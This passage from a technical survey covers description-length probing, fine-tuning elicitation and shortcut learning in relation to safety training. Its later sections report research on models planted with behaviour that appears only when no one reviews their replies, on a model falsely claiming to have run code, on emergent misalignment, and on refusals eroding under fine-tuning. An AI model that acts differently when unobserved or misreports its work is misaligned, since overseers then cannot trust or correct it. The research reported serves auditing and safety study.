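The variational and online (prequential) codes described earlier both apply here, with the probe as the model. For the variational code, Voita and Titov used a prior that favors removing whole neurons, so training prunes the probe while shortening the code. For the online code, they retrained the probe on growing shares of the data, from 0.1% to 50%.

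Codelength measures what Voita and Titov call the "amount of effort" needed to reach a given accuracy. If two probes both reach 97% accuracy, but one does so after seeing 1% of the labels and the other only after seeing half, the second has a much longer online code because it encoded far more labels before it could predict them well. In the variational code, the extra effort takes the form of more weights that need precise values.

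Voita and Titov use regret to estimate how much of the online codelength describes the probe. This estimate can mislead on its own, so it is safer to compare total codelengths. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) reports that this part of the code was generally smallest for randomly initialized language models. A likely reason is that a probe that learns little has a short description.

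### Real tags, random tags and random networks

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without its context, and layers 1 and 2 add context.

| ELMo layer | Tags | Accuracy | Variational code, kbit | Online code, kbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
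| 1 | Real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

A uniform code would need more than 5,000 kbit for the 950,028 training tags, so even the random ones compress well. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, whereas a real one can also depend on the sentence, since "love" may be a noun or a verb. Both codes rank the two sets more sensibly than accuracy does, giving the real tags a shorter description than the random ones.

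The reason is the same as for the duplicated safety requests described earlier. The 950,028 tags belong to far fewer distinct words, so a probe can become accurate by memorizing, but the code still includes all the bits needed to specify a random tag for each new word.

Pruning also left smaller probes for the real tags than for the random ones. At layer 1, the variational probe kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

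Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. Earlier researchers had found that probes do surprisingly well on such networks, because a random network still passes on much of its input. At layer 1, probes for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained network and 95.7% on the random one, but the online code was 192 kbit long for the trained network and 294 kbit for the random one. For labeling phrases, the accuracies were 86.4% and 77.6%, and the codes were 570 and 1,081 kbit long. Across seven language tasks at this layer, the random network's online code was 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as the trained network's.

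The one exception was at layer 2, on the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kbit, against 56.8 for the trained one), but the online code was still shorter for the trained network. Small differences in codelength can therefore depend on the choice of code.

### Stability across settings and seeds

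Voita and Titov tried ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 neurons. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but all ten had shorter codes for the real tags. The online code for the real tags took 87 to 96 kbit at layer 1 and 107 to 116 kbit at layer 2, so the code was shortest at layer 1 for every probe.

The codelengths for random tags were less stable. At layer 1 they ranged from 477 to 790 kbit, and the smallest probes had the longest codelengths, probably because they had trouble memorizing so many words. The ranking held steady across probes, but the ratio between the two tasks' codelengths varied, so an analyst should not treat that ratio as a property of the language model.

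Changing the random seed could change which layer had the higher accuracy. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%. Over five seeds, the codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart.

The variational and online code lengths also agreed to within about 17% on the part-of-speech and control tasks. This is surprising because the variational code was far longer in Blier and Ollivier's experiments on images. Voita and Titov speculate that the particular variational method caused the earlier result.

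### Dependence on the probe and the amount of data

A codelength depends on both the representation and the method used to learn from it. All ten of those probes were ordinary networks with one or two hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't show that a linear probe or a Transformer would rank the layers the same way.

The same is true of control tasks. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn random tags, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which probes a language model by prompting it, reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that the method learns little by itself. Voita and Titov's results support the objection, since the same kind of probe needed 302 kbit for the random tags at layer 0 and 717 kbit at layer 2. The representation therefore affects how easily a probe can memorize.

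*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that the amount of data can reverse a ranking of representations. In its theoretical example, each input is a string of d binary digits, and the label depends on whether a fixed but unknown subset of the digits contains an odd number of 1s. One representation is the string itself, and the other is the label with some errors.

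Suppose strings have 100 digits and 10% of the noisy labels are wrong. With the noisy representation, even a perfect probe needs 0.47 bits per label, no matter how many examples it sees. With the raw strings, each independent example gives one equation about the hidden subset, and a probe that can solve these equations makes no mistakes after 100 of them. For 100 labels, the noisy representation has the shorter code, at about 47 bits against nearly 100. For 1,000 labels, it needs 469 bits, while the raw strings still need only 100. Similarly, in safety data, a small probing dataset could make a feature for "sounds dangerous" look better than a precise feature for harm.

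Whitney and colleagues therefore proposed surplus description length (SDL), which measures the cost of learning to predict well enough instead of the cost of one particular dataset:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

Lᵢ is the expected loss on new cases of a probe trained on i examples, and ε is the tolerance, the loss that the analyst will accept. Once the probe's loss falls below ε, further labels add nothing to the surplus. For the invented rule learner from earlier, with ε = 0.05 bits, the surplus is 47.5 + 27.5 + 25 + 10 = 110 bits after 400 labels and stays there with further labels. The lookup learner's loss never falls to ε, so after 1,000 labels the analyst can report only that its surplus is at least 950 bits. Excess description length doesn't use a tolerance, so it always has a definite value, even for a learner that has failed.

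Whitney and colleagues tested both measures on handwritten digits and on parts of speech. The table gives codelengths in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), with a tolerance of 0.1 for SDL.

| Task and representation | Codelength, small dataset | Codelength, large dataset | SDL, large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: network trained on other images | 123 | 2,165 | 261 |
| Digits: raw pixels | 147 | 5,002 | 1,837 |
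| Digits: autoencoder trained on digits | 94 | 4,898 | more than 1,705 |
| Parts of speech: ELMo layer 0 | 885 | 92,403 | more than 40,883 |
| Parts of speech: ELMo layer 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 2,765 |
| Parts of speech: ELMo layer 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 7,070 |

The small datasets had 60 digits and 461 words, and the large ones had 31,936 and 474,838. The autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) and ELMo's layer 0 gave the shortest codes with little data, but other representations gave shorter ones with more data. On the small datasets, SDL gave only lower bounds, because no representation had reached the tolerance.

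SDL still requires some arbitrary choices. If ε is below the lowest achievable loss, the sum is infinite for every representation. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data, or choosing it to suit the application. They also acknowledge that the result still depends on the probe and its training settings. To address this, they propose combining several probes, for instance with Blier and Ollivier's switching method.

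### Information that was already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. A model computes its activations from the text, and computation cannot add information. If T is the property, S the sentence and R its representation, the mutual information between them (how many bits one provides about the other) satisfies

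I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If every request has a different representation, someone could in principle recover the request from its representation. The activations then hold exactly as much information about harmfulness as the request does, whether the network is trained or random. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it, and that analysts should use the most accurate probe they can find.

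They estimated this information for multilingual BERT, another language model, in 11 languages, and compared the estimates with those for simple word vectors that ignore context. BERT's representations gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five languages. The estimate for grammatical relations was higher in all 11, but by at most 12%.

Some of the part-of-speech estimates were lower for BERT than for the word vectors, for example by 2% in Basque and Finnish. The true information can't be lower, because a perfect probe could work out the word from BERT's representation and then look up its vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes could not learn to do this from limited data. Information can be present but hard to extract, and codelength measures that difficulty. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading and call on researchers to define "ease of extraction"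 more rigorously. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan but is little use to anyone who can't decrypt it.

An MDL probe measures how easily a particular kind of probe can extract harmfulness from a model's activations. The natural baseline is a probe trained only on the prompt's words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) made this comparison for harmful requests, using ordinary probes rather than MDL probes. The activation probes clearly outperformed the word-only probes on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the activation probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful.

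### Readable features and used features

A probe can read a feature that the model does not use. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found a case in which a feature became easier to read as models relied on it less. They studied BERT models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn the shortcut of answering that the second sentence follows if all its words also appear in the first. Several debiasing methods train models to avoid this shortcut.

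Mendelson and Belinkov probed for the overlap itself and reported compression, which is the uniform codelength divided by the online codelength. Higher compression means the feature is easier to read from the model's representations. The last column gives accuracy on cases where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

| BERT model | Compression of word overlap | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
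|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | not applicable |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | not applicable |
| Fine-tuned normally | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned with the debiasing method that raised compression most | 4.9 | 74.0% |

On this dataset, every debiasing method improved accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails, but also made the overlap easier to extract from the model's representations. On a second dataset, two of the methods gave lower compression than normal fine-tuning. Strengthening one method step by step raised compression further. A possible explanation is that a model has to detect the overlap to discount it, but the experiment did not test this.

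The absolute compression figures look too high. The probe on the random network was right about 60% of the time on balanced yes/no labels. At that accuracy, encoding a label takes at least 0.8 bits, so compression can't exceed about 1.25. The reported 1.4 is close to what a guessing probe would get if the calculation divided a code length in bits by one in nats. This mistake would inflate every entry by the same factor and leave the comparisons unchanged.

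Unused features can also come back into use. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned models to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They measured the correlation between the share of women in each occupation and the gap in accuracy between women and men. Training on equal numbers of women and men per occupation lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but the probe's compression of gender labels fell only from 4.12 to 3.57. When they then retrained only the final classification layer, the correlation rose to 0.70.

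Removing names and gendered words from the training biographies produced the opposite pattern, with compression falling to 1.70 but the correlation only to 0.70. Across these methods, how easily gender could be read from the representations did not track how biased the predictions were. High compression was still a useful warning that the debiased behavior might be shallow.

How easily a probe can read a feature may be better at predicting whether a model will use that feature after further training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that they could predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model's decisions from how extractable the feature was after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. This suggests that an analyst could probe a model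 before safety training to learn whether training would more easily pick up "is harmful" or "sounds dangerous".

### Probing before and after safety training

Researchers still use MDL probes on language models, mostly to study properties of language and bias. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the online code to features of speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies MDL probes to gender. The recent experiments on harmful requests described here use ordinary probes, but their results are relevant to interpreting a codelength.

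To test safety training, an analyst could take 1,000 labeled requests that were not in the safety data and compute the codelength of the labels twice, once from the original model's activations and once from the safety-trained model's. Both measurements should use the same layer, token position, probe and request order. Repeating the pair of measurements on requests from the safety data would help detect memorization.

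If the codelength on new requests falls from 600 bits to 150, safety training has made harmfulness easier to decode from the model's representations in cases the training did not cover. Memorizing the trained answers would be unlikely to have this effect. If the codelength falls only on the trained requests, memorization is the more likely explanation. But even a large drop on new requests does not show that the model refuses because it detects harmfulness, since word overlap became easier to decode in models that relied on it less.

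If the codelength is 150 bits both before and after safety training, the original model already distinguished harmful requests. During training, the model may have learned a general rule that connects this distinction to refusal, or it may equally have memorized answers to particular requests without using the distinction. The codelength would be the same in either case.

This ambiguous result may be common. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, a probe trained on a base model was about as accurate on that model's instruction-tuned and distilled successors, in all four model families tested. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) found that probes for refused content sometimes transfer from base models, and concluded that instruction tuning changes surface behavior more than representations.

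Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied the reverse change, in which a model loses some of its refusals. They fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data such as general instructions and math problems, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. They trained linear probes for harmfulness on the original chat models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

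At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Probing only at that token would have shown no difference between models that refuse and models that mostly comply.

The change appeared at the last token before the reply, part of the formatting that marks the start of the model's turn. There, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The requests that a model complied with had moved furthest toward the harmless side. The result of a before-and-after comparison can therefore depend on which token position is measured.

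An MDL probe would have missed part of this change because it trains from scratch on each model. When Cao and colleagues trained new probes on the fine-tuned models, the separation at the last token before the reply was 67% of the original, compared with 38% for the frozen probes. Some of the information had only moved to a different direction in the activations, where a new probe could find it. Using both kinds of probe is worthwhile because a frozen probe can detect such a move and a new one measures what is still accessible.

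The near-perfect scores came partly from differences between the sources of the harmful and harmless requests. When the harmful requests came from other sources and the harmless ones were written to look harmful, the probes on the original chat models ranked a random pair correctly only 67% to 93% of the time at the last token of the request. A short codelength could also reflect the style of a dataset, so the harmful and harmless requests should match in source, length and wording as far as possible.

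Cao and colleagues leave open whether the change in activations before the reply causes the loss of refusals or merely accompanies it. To find out, an analyst would have to alter those activations directly and see whether the model starts or stops refusing.

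## How few bits it takes to adapt a pretrained model

The probing experiments suggest that many models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones before any safety training. Training such a model to refuse only has to connect this existing distinction to refusal. That connection can take very few bits to describe, whether the new behavior is robust or easy to undo.

A pretrained model may be close to a language in which harm is a primitive term. Fine-tuning then needs to add only the equivalent of one sentence, because the model has already learned about weapons, poisons and fraud from text. The counting argument about 50-bit rules still works, provided the pretraining data did not contain the safety labels. But the 50 bits now measure how much the developer had to add to what the model already knew, rather than how complicated the rule is.

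Donoway and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is 2 + 2?" and might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". If the model can already add, it only needs to learn which kind of reply the developer wants. If the three kinds are equally likely, specifying the right one takes about 1.6 bits, and the model can then answer sums that don't appear in the fine-tuning data.

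### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Researchers call fine-tuning elicitation when it brings out an ability the model already has, and teaching when the model has to learn a new one. The difference matters in safety evaluations because a model that has a dangerous ability but doesn't show it can score the same as a model without it, yet someone with little data and computing power could bring the ability out.

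*Bits That Count*, the experimental companion to Donoway and colleagues' theory, uses excess description length (EDL) to distinguish elicitation from teaching. Its tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models were Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which was trained on simple children's stories.

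They measured how EDL per token of the training labels changed as the training set grew. It fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. The toy models from earlier behave the same way. EDL per example falls steadily when one example settles a choice between two rules, but rises at first in the task with 100 separate concepts.

A rising curve is evidence that the model had to learn something, but not that it learned a rule, since the learner in the 100-concept task produces a rising curve with only a lookup table. Donoway and colleagues point out that EDL per example can fall before it rises, because models usually learn the answer format quickly. An analyst who tests only small training sets could therefore mistake teaching for elicitation.

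In the same experiments, LoRA adapters did noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once EDL per trainable parameter passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. These thresholds may not be storage limits. Adapters that Tan and colleagues filled with random tokens held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. If those figures carry over, adapters in the elicitation experiments fell behind while using at most 5% of their capacity. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is an open question.

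The best evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference is an experiment in which the researchers first taught models to multiply using operator notation, then measured EDL on a target task that needed multiplication. Learning multiplication first turned the target task from a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. EDL does not simply reflect the amount of training, since it fell to nearly zero in the shuffled-label runs mentioned earlier.

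The measurement after pre-teaching leaves out the bits for multiplication, which went into the model during the earlier round of training. The lower count therefore doesn't mean that the whole skill takes fewer bits to learn. Similarly, the bit count for safety training will be low if the model has already learned to refuse from someone else's data.

### Training a handful of parameters

An earlier paper from the same group, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025), counted trainable parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. As the number of trained parameters increased, the share of the gap recovered rose slowly, then steeply,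 and then leveled off. A logistic curve fitted this relationship across task formats, model sizes and model families.

Choosing the parameters at random keeps the description short, because the receiver can reproduce the choice from a seed. Specifying each hand-picked parameter in an 8-billion-weight model would take up to 33 bits. At 16 bits per value, 10 parameters take 160 bits, which is too few for the table of 1,000 safety answers. A hundred parameters take 1,600 bits, which would be enough in theory, but by Tan and colleagues' figures they could store only a few hundred bits in practice.

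Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, while adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model reached 91% accuracy. Their method, TinyLoRA, is the one that Zhu and colleagues later used for their guarantees.

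It is unclear how much the 13 numbers contributed to that result. The paper's text gives an accuracy of 76% before training, but its results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one, so the gain on GSM8K could be 15 percentage points or only about 3. Separate training runs on harder problems give better evidence.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | Average of six math benchmarks |
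|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7% | 55.2% |

On the six-benchmark average, 13 parameters recovered about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 recovered 87%.

The size of the update needed depended heavily on the training method. On GSM8K, training 13 parameters gave 83% accuracy with supervised fine-tuning and 91% with reinforcement learning, while training 120 gave 84% and 95%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* attributes this to how much information the model must absorb under each method. A supervised example includes every detail of the reply's wording, and nothing marks which details matter. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal is the reward, which is at most one bit per sampled answer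 if answers are graded only as right or wrong. A large supervised update therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the ability beforehand, since many of the bits may describe wording.

Larger pretrained models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern for the number of training examples. Fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the model DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, but the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse.

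### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results bear on an older dispute about what a language model learns after pretraining. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which style of reply to use. Their evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well.

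*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for the hypothesis into three kinds. Some researchers adapted models with few examples, some changed few parameters, and some changed no weights and only wrote a good prompt. It was unclear whether these results were evidence of the same thing, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "abilities" precisely.

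Critics exploited the same vagueness. Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Lambert, reasoned that if a model already has an ability, a little fine-tuning should bring it to its best performance. On many tasks performance kept improving with more training, so they judged the hypothesis incomplete. Chen and colleagues defined superficial knowledge as what a model can show after retraining only its output layer. They found that reasoning tasks needed more than that and concluded that fine-tuning on such tasks is not superficial.

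### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the disputed terms with a length in bits. A task T consists of a distribution over inputs and a function that scores each answer. Its complexity at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on average.

Without θ, the same definition gives the complexity of the task from scratch. The hypothesis is then that many tasks are very complex from scratch but have short programs given the pretrained model. Unlike codes for a fixed list of labels, this measure requires the program to do well on the whole distribution, so memorizing the training answers is not enough.

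Nobody can compute the shortest length, for the same reason that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built programs in Python and used the shortest ones they found as upper bounds. They did not count the code of standard libraries. The programs were of three kinds:

- **Compressed data.** The program contains training examples that the model itself has compressed. It decodes them and trains on them batch by batch, like the receiver in the prequential code. But it has to contain the questions as well as the answers, because nobody has sent the questions in advance.
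- **Compressed adapters.** The program contains the values of a LoRA adapter. In one version, training also chooses the adapter's rank and how precisely to store each matrix.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task, which it places before each input.

Researchers tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two Olmo3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion, on mathematics, English-to-French translation and instruction following. Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed data among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

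Before adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the 32-billion-weight model to 72.2%. If this was a prompt program, as the shortest ones usually were, the Python script accounts for 3,704 of those bits and the prompt for about 650. The model reached 78.4% with 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, which is about the size of one ImageNet photograph and far smaller than the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

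For detecting memorization, though, 151 kilobytes is not small. It would hold the table of 1,000 safety answers 1,200 times over.

Reaching 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits as reaching 72.2%, so under this definition a task can take few bits to do fairly well but many more to do as well as possible. Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that performance improves slowly is therefore compatible with the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues' result is also somewhat weaker evidence against it. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained only the output layer, the programs were both longer and less accurate than others they had found, so the failure of that method does not show that the task needs a long program.

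The new definition still doesn't settle whether alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how few bits, or how high a score, should count as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between bits and score. They kept the hypothesis's old name, but say that by "alignment" they mean adapting a model to a task, not alignment in the AI safety sense. Their instruction-following test checks rules such as writing in lowercase or avoiding commas. If a short program can adapt a model to follow such rules, that is not evidence that a short program could make it refuse harmful requests, still less make it want to avoid harm.

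### Random, pretrained and post-trained weights

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurement at different stages of training to find out which stage makes short programs possible. With randomly initialized weights, no program they tried got the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 above 1.1% on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, the best score was 67.6%, which required a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, the developer's further training for chat and reasoning, extending the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score.

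The pretrained SmolLM3 model reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a complete copy of the fine-tuned model at 16 bits per weight. That bound is much looser than it has to be, because a program could produce the same model by storing the fine-tuning data, which take only about 30 million bits, and repeating the training. Post-training probably shortened the best program by a factor of thousands, not millions.

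Part of that reduction may also have occurred because the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and the instruction-following test. Like the multiplication lessons, post-training may have supplied the missing bits before the measurement began. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and added tests on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

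Their conditional measure could be used in safety. If releasing a model's weights greatly reduces the length of the shortest program for a dangerous task, it makes that task easier. But the exact reduction can't be determined, because that requires knowing the length of the shortest program without the model.

### What fits in a small update

A 208-bit update that makes the model answer all 1,000 safety requests correctly cannot be a full lookup table, so most of the correct answers must come from a pattern in the labels or from something the model already had. The update could still contain a list of about 30 exceptions.

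The limit applies only to what fine-tuning added. If the model memorized the answers during pretraining, a very short update may be enough to make it output them. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* raises this possibility for its own results, noting that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Llama at every scale tested. For safety training, testing the model on requests written after its pretraining data were collected addresses this problem.

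A small update can also change which behavior the model shows without removing the alternatives. In experiments on small tasks with known procedures, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning changed pretrained abilities very little, and that further fine-tuning could revive abilities that had seemed to disappear.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues tested whether small updates could reveal behavior that a model normally conceals. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They also trained five control models that always behaved well. Ten methods of provoking bad behavior, such as writing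 the start of the reply for the model, did not distinguish the two groups.

Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 450 open examples of the bad behavior, without the special system prompt, updating only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behavior picked it up more strongly than its control. The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false claims to have run code. Updating 5% of an adapter produced 64% as much of this behavior as updating the whole adapter. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model.

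The share of parameters had to be large enough for the models to learn anything, but small enough that the controls did not do as well as the other models. Kane and colleagues do not know how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behavior, and it requires examples of the behavior the auditor suspects. But the experiments show that two models can look alike in ordinary tests even when one needs a much smaller change to make it misbehave.

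A change can take few bits to describe without being shallow. Setting every weight to zero takes only a few bits, but it destroys everything the model learned, and undoing it would take billions of bits. Deleting a LoRA adapter also takes only a few bits, and it restores the original model exactly, however well the adapter's rule worked on new cases.

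## Why a short description does not show which rule was learned

Compression can show that a model has not stored its training answers one by one, but several short rules may fit the same training cases. Suppose all 500 harmful requests in the safety data contain at least one of 20 words, such as "bomb" or "poison", and none of the 500 harmless requests do. "Refuse what would cause harm" and "refuse when one of these words appears" then give the same answers to all 1,000 requests. If one model follows the first rule and another follows the second with equal confidence, the training labels have the same codelength under both models.

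The other measures don't reliably separate the two models either. The prequential codelength depends on how quickly a model learns to predict the labels, and a model could learn either rule quickly. Excess description length adds a test set, but Donoway and colleagues take the test cases from the training distribution, where the rules agree. Yang and colleagues derive a bound from regret, but it applies to a random split of one sample, so even a tighter version would not cover new kinds of requests.

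To tell the rules apart, an analyst needs a set of requests in which wording no longer predicts harm. The table describes a shifted test set of 400 requests, 100 of each kind. Each model gives 99% probability to the answer its rule prescribes.

| Request | Correct answer | Harm rule | Word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a listed word | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless, without a listed word | Answer | Answer | Answer |
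| Harmful, without a listed word (for example, in another language) | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmless, with a listed word ("How do I make a bath bomb?") | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Codelength of the 400 correct labels | | 6 bits | 1,332 bits |

Encoding the 400 answers using coin-toss predictions would take 400 bits, so the word rule does far worse than chance here. On 400 requests like the training ones, encoding the answers would take about 6 bits with either model.

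Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) state in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that generalizing to a different distribution requires information beyond independent examples from the training distribution. They mention counterfactual examples and data from several environments as possible sources. In the safety data, a few requests about bath bombs would provide this information, since each would add 6.6 bits to the description length under the word rule.

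### Shortcuts and the amount of data

Usually a shortcut fits most of the training data but not all of it. Which rule gives the shorter total then depends on how much data there is. For a model p and N training labels, Marty and colleagues split the expected total, apart from the unavoidable randomness of the labels, into

L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits that describe the model. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that result from using p instead of the true probabilities. The first cost is fixed and the second grows with the data, so a simple shortcut s beats a more complex but more predictive rule r until

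N = (L(r) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(r)).

If the harm rule takes 200 more bits to describe than the word rule but saves 0.4 bits per label, it gives the shorter total once there are more than 500 labels. With very little data, memorization can give the shortest total, because a table of 30 labels is shorter than a 50-bit rule.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit in a colored image was 5 or higher. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right label, while the color gave it 75% of the time. Relying on color therefore left 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. The theory predicted that networks would use color when they had few training images and shape when they had many.

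A second experiment used images with 15% of the labels flipped, so even a network that recognized every digit would get 15% of the labels wrong. The images came from two environments in which red and green had opposite meanings, and a watermark in the last column of pixels identified the environment. Watermark and color together determined every label, including the flipped ones, but a network could use them only by memorizing 100 random watermark patterns. The theory predicted that networks would use shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switch to the watermark at larger ones.

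To estimate L(p) for each feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on images in which they had shuffled all the other features, and added up the excess loss during learning. They then trained networks on the unshuffled images. They tested which feature each network relied on by shuffling one feature at a time in the test images and measuring the drop in accuracy. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicted a sudden switch.

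The second experiment is more worrying for safety training. With enough data, the solution with the shortest total description would fail in a new environment, and the networks had used the intended feature only because data was scarce. Something similar could happen if harmful and harmless requests come from different sources. Formatting might then predict the labels better than harm does, especially where human labelers disagree about what is harmful. However, the networks had two hidden layers and the features were cleanly separated, and nobody has run the same test on a language model's refusals.

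### Rules that are broader than intended

A word list is too narrow in some respects, but the easiest rule to learn can also be too broad. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. In 2025, Betley and others reported that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly harmful, deceptive or contrary to human values.

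In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a chat model on bad medical advice to investigate why models don't learn only that narrow behavior. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Two rules, "give bad advice on medical questions" and "behave badly everywhere", fit the training data equally well. To get a model to learn only the narrow rule, they had to add a penalty for changing its predictions in other domains. With the penalty, a model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This shows that the network could represent the narrow rule, though ordinary training did not find it.

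Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of update: a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a rank-32 adapter, and a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the activations of one layer). They rescaled each update to a range of norms, or overall sizes. The general solution reached a lower training loss, typically at a smaller norm. Adding random noise also raised the narrow solution's loss faster than the general solution's. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

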